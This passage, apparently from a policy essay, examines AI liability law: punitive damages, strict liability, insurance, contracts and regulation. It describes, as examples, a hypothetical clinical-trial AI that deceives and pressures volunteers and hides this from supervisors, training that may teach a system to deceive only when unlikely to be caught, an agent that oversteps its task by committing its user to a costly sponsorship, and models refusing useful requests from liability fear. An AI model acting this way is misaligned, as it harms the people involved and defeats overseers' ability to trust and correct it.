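Weil's (2024) *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* proposes changes that would address several of these problems for the most capable systems. Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance, with coverage that rises with their models' dangerous capabilities. Courts would also make them pay punitive damages for risks too large to insure, when a smaller accident showed that such a risk had existed.

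His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million. The developer could not pay for such a catastrophe if it happened, so the court charges it for the risk while it can still pay.

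The approach is ingenious, but the award depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. A jury that put it at 0.02% would award $200 million. Weil replies that any policy against catastrophes needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed. The approach also works only if the smaller accident happens. If nine out of ten dangerous systems give no such warning, the developer of the tenth should pay for all ten, and $20 billion would bankrupt many companies. Weil accepts on the Institute for Law & AI's blog that liability handles such risks badly when warnings are unlikely.

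The legal obstacles are serious too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the malice or recklessness requirement, but a legislature can't override the constitutional limit.

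Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree most about strict liability. Weil argues that under negligence law, developers aren't liable when a model does something nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court can't name the precaution they should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, as it is when a drug company sells a medicine too harmful for anyone to take. In the lawsuits he found over models' misbehavior, no developer argued that it could not have predicted or prevented what the model did. The developers all say they took reasonable precautions, perhaps because a jury would take the other defense as an admission of recklessness.

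Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for a model that its developer knew to be dangerous, but weaker for a popular general-purpose model with a small chance of doing something terrible. A jury would have to weigh that chance against the model's usefulness to millions of people, and might easily decide that releasing it was reasonable.

He would adopt part of Weil's position through a "malfunction" rule. If an agent did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong in a human, the victim could go to the jury without more evidence of carelessness, and the developer could still try to prove that it had been careful. This would spare victims from having to find an expert witness, which can be hard when many of the people who understand these models used to work for the developers and may still own their shares.

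### Avoiding liability and alignment

An aligned agent does what its developer and users intend and avoids harming others. A developer that wants to avoid liability needs an agent that never causes a harm someone can prove, trace to the company and sue over. These goals overlap a good deal. A developer that must pay when its agent hacks a bank will want an agent that doesn't, and under strict liability it will also want better ways to prevent such hacks.

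A developer's incentive to avoid lawsuits diverges from its incentive to align its system when the cheapest way to avoid them is to get rid of the evidence. Suppose the clinical-trial developer trains its next system on examples of deception that supervisors caught. The system may stop deceiving people, or it may deceive them only when it is less likely to be caught. The developer's legal costs would fall in either case. Weil acknowledges this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He calls it a Goodhart problem, meaning that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages on how closely the accidents are connected to that risk, so that a company gains most from fixing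 the failures that signal something worse. That seems the right principle, but the jury would have to make another very difficult estimate.

Some harms also create no legal liability. Weil lists political disinformation and the effect of one company's release on its rivals, which may rush to catch up and take less care. Alignment research has the opposite problem, because a company that discovers a better method can't easily keep the benefit to itself. Liability gives the company a reason to look for methods that protect its own agents, but no reason to help with everyone else's. Weil would use subsidies and prizes to encourage research that helps other developers too.

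### Cheaper ways to avoid blame

Developers might add approval buttons to keep an agent at a lower level of automation, and these buttons could also reduce the damages they pay. In the heating example, a developer that bears the whole loss does best by installing the safeguard, at a total cost of $60,000. Suppose it instead adds an "approve" button that users press without reading, and juries therefore cut its share of the loss to one third. It can then skip the safeguard and expect to pay $26,667. The button saves the developer $33,333 (per year, if these are annual figures), but expected harm is $50,000 higher than with the safeguard.

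There is no good evidence that developers of AI agents add approval buttons to shift blame to users. Anthropic has moved toward fewer approval requests in Claude Code, and convenience probably gives other companies a reason to do the same. Companies already commonly use an easier method, making the user the approver on paper, as Meta's terms do with advertisers.

Developers can also limit their liability by refusing useful requests. Suppose a developer earns 10 cents from answering a question about drug doses, the answer is worth $20 to a nurse, and one answer in a million leads to a lawsuit costing $500,000. The expected legal cost is 50 cents per answer. The answer is well worth giving, but the developer loses 40 cents each time and would do better to refuse. Fear of judicial mistakes strengthens this effect. Shavell finds that people who can't be sure how a court will judge their care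 tend to take too much.

Competition limits refusals because annoyed users can leave. The limited evidence suggests that refusals roughly follow legal risk. Developers have faced many lawsuits over copyrighted books and have trained models not to repeat them, and the Raines allege that OpenAI was stricter about copyright than about self-harm. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protecting developers from liability for their customers' misuse if a government-authorized private body certifies them. Reducing developers' fear of liability this way would help the nurse, but it would also remove much of their reason to go beyond whatever the certifier checks.

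The most worrying way developers could respond is by looking for fewer dangers and recording less. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the developer knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this to lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where a company may rationally decide not to test. He thinks the problem is worse for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. Strict liability would only partly help. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but a jury would still punish a company that knew about the danger.

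Suppose complete logs raise the chance that a victim can prove a case from 30% to 90%. A developer facing $80,000 of provable harm then expects to pay $72,000 with logs and $24,000 without them. By the same reasoning as for victims who don't sue, a court could remove the advantage of missing logs by tripling the damages. Ramakrishnan similarly suggests extra damages for developers that failed to investigate and disclose an incident or never hired independent investigators.

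*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that documenting risk management can make developers safer and save them money. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, so a developer has a better defense if it follows a recognized standard and can prove that it did. This helps a company whose records show good decisions, but it offers little benefit to one that suspects its records will look bad. Regulators would most like to see the second company's records.

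AI developers' behavior so far is mixed. Anthropic searched its records for intrusions and disclosed what it found, while California accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its incidents. Neither example shows how liability affected the company's behavior, because customers, regulators and the press were also watching.

Logs could protect users as well. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao argues that logs should be the main evidence of where an agent departed from the task its user authorized, and that keeping them should be part of a developer's duty of care. In this case, a log would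 show whether the agent asked him about the sponsorship.

### Contracts that move the loss

A contract between the parties can override the way a court would divide the loss. Software companies have long sold their products "as is" and disclaimed all liability in contracts that customers can't negotiate, and those disclaimers have mostly survived. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that manufacturers of physical goods disclaimed liability in the same way until courts threw out their disclaimers in the mid-20th century.

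Developers can also make business customers promise to repay them for any damages. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), they use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test the underlying model, let alone fix it. In the heating example, a jury might give the developer 60% of the fault, and the contract could then pass all of it to the heating company. The developer's real share would be zero, and it would have no reason to add the safeguard. The tenant could still sue the developer, so the promise is only as good as the heating company's bank balance. (The copyright indemnities that large providers offer run the other way, from developer to customer.)

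The defense of such contracts is that businesses can look after themselves. A heating company that accepts the risk can ask for a lower price or insist on the safeguard, and then the safeguard gets built no matter who pays for the damage. This works when the customer can judge the risk and choose among suppliers. A large bank may be able to do both, but a small company renting a model from one of a few developers usually can't. The institute's model law would void promises to repay a developer and make the developer strictly liable, but only for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so the contract would still determine who pays for a burst pipe.

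### What insurers can do

Insurance could solve some of these problems by putting a price on risk before anything goes wrong. If an insurer can verify the heating safeguard, it can charge about $80,000 without it and $30,000 with it, plus its own costs. Spending $30,000 on the safeguard then saves the developer $50,000 in premiums. If the insurer can't verify the safeguard, it has to charge every developer the same, and an insured developer has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

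Weil would require developers to buy insurance before they release a dangerous model, or show that they have enough capital to go without it. An insurer would then have to consider the model safe enough to cover. Even an overconfident developer that ignores the risk of lawsuits would have to pay the premium up front. But insurance can't replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, explains that companies won't pay to insure against costs that nobody can make them bear.

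Insurers have so far been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a business's insurer adopts them, its ordinary liability policy may not cover what its AI system does. Start-ups such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI and Testudo are trying to offer this cover by working out how to price the risk. An employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, wonders whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help their clients win lawsuits.

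Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is hopeful about insurers because of what happened with cyberattacks. Insurers in the 2010s couldn't assess that risk either, and their nervousness helped make precautions such as multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more doubtful that insurance and liability can be the main way to regulate AI safety. Multi-factor authentication was a known, inexpensive precaution that insurers only had to demand. They can demand frost protection in the same way, but nobody yet has a reliable fix for agents that deceive.

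Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive overall. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld notes that liability insurers often pay for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Customers pay for both policies, covering the liability premiums through higher prices. If strict liability greatly expands this double coverage, the extra cost may outweigh the gain in safety. His point applies much less to a tenant whose belongings are flooded or a company that is hacked, because either may be uninsured.

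### Evidence from other industries

AI liability is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on safety, so the best evidence comes from older products, such as medical implants. Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon began to fail. Their maker, Vitek, went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont largely won, but the cases cost it far more than it had earned from implants. Large suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change, and found that implant patents fell by about a third.

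Developers of general-purpose models resemble DuPont in some ways. They supply an ingredient for thousands of products, earn little from most of them, and have more money than the companies that build on their models. If they were held responsible for every use, they might refuse to supply risky fields such as medicine. But DuPont sold a plain material and did not help design the implant, while an AI developer's training largely determines how an agent behaves. The study also counted patents, so it can't show how many of the lost implants would have been dangerous.

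Liability doesn't always discourage new products. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with moderate liability costs spent more on research, and that spending fell only where those costs were very high. At the average level of liability costs, research spending relative to sales was about 15% higher. Some of that research was presumably into safer designs. Galasso and Luo found a similar response after newspapers reported in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients excessive radiation. Patents for ways to reduce the dose increased, although the pressure came from worried customers as well as lawyers.

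The effect on accidents is less clear. American employers have to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, and insurers charge large employers more if their workers get hurt more often. Moore and Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths might be up to a third higher without this system. The system is the most encouraging precedent for combining strict liability with insurance, though insurers had decades of data on workplace injuries to help them set prices. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia concluded that no-fault insurance that limited drivers' liability raised traffic deaths by several percent in the states that adopted it.

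Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd reported the opposite in 2007. They compared US states from 1981 to 2000 and found that most limits on lawsuits were associated with fewer non-traffic accidental deaths. One possible reason is that lawsuits raise the price of life-saving things such as medicines and doctors' services. All these studies compare places or industries that also differ in other ways, so no single study is a good basis for a firm conclusion.

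Drivers may also be a poor guide to how developers respond to liability. Shavell suggests that lawsuits may do little to make people drive carefully, because they already fear being hurt themselves. An AI developer is rarely hurt by its own agent, so its care depends more on the threat of having to pay damages.

Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear harm to their reputation more than having to pay damages, and a study finding that private lawsuits helped to start car recalls. The Raines' lawyers have alleged that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, a claim that few customers would otherwise have heard. Negligence suits reveal more about a company's conduct than strict liability suits would, because the victim has to investigate what the company did wrong.

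### Lawsuits or rules set in advance

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

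Their argument has strengths. A company knows its own models better than any regulator does, and liability leaves it free to find the cheapest way of making them safe. Weil adds that rules work well for enforcing known precautions but do a poor job of making companies look for new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so regulators have no complete list of precautions to impose.

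But the case for liability as the best guarantee assumes stronger law than now exists. Weil, perhaps its most committed academic supporter, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody legally responsible, according to Stanciuc. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it also remains unsettled how developers and users would share the blame. No court has set those shares, so developers can't plan around them. Without strict liability, Weil's other changes or something like them, Bessent's guarantee mainly covers harms that a victim can trace to a careless company with enough money to pay.

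The government, too, combines lawsuits with rules. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation. In a 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he wrote that strict regulation might be premature. His 2026 article says that regulation in advance is urgently necessary because, under any liability rule, developers learn less about their models than they should and can't pay for the worst harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are slow. The suits over ChatGPT and suicide may take years, by which time OpenAI will have replaced the model several times.

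Rules and lawsuits can also strengthen each other. A court usually treats breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of carelessness, so a rule about testing makes a victim's case easier to prove. But following the rules doesn't normally excuse a company that should have done more. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and safeguards, which may give victims some of the evidence they lack. But Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps penalties at $1 million. That would hardly affect a developer's choice between the $200 million safety program and the $10 million one.

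Weil objects that regulators will set some rules too strictly and others too loosely. This is a good reason not to have them dictate how developers train models, but a weaker objection to rules about gathering information, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities, keep logs and let outsiders inspect them. No regulator could have listed in advance everything that OpenAI's agents did in July. But a rule could have required that someone with the power to stop the tests investigate the message board when staff first saw it in May.
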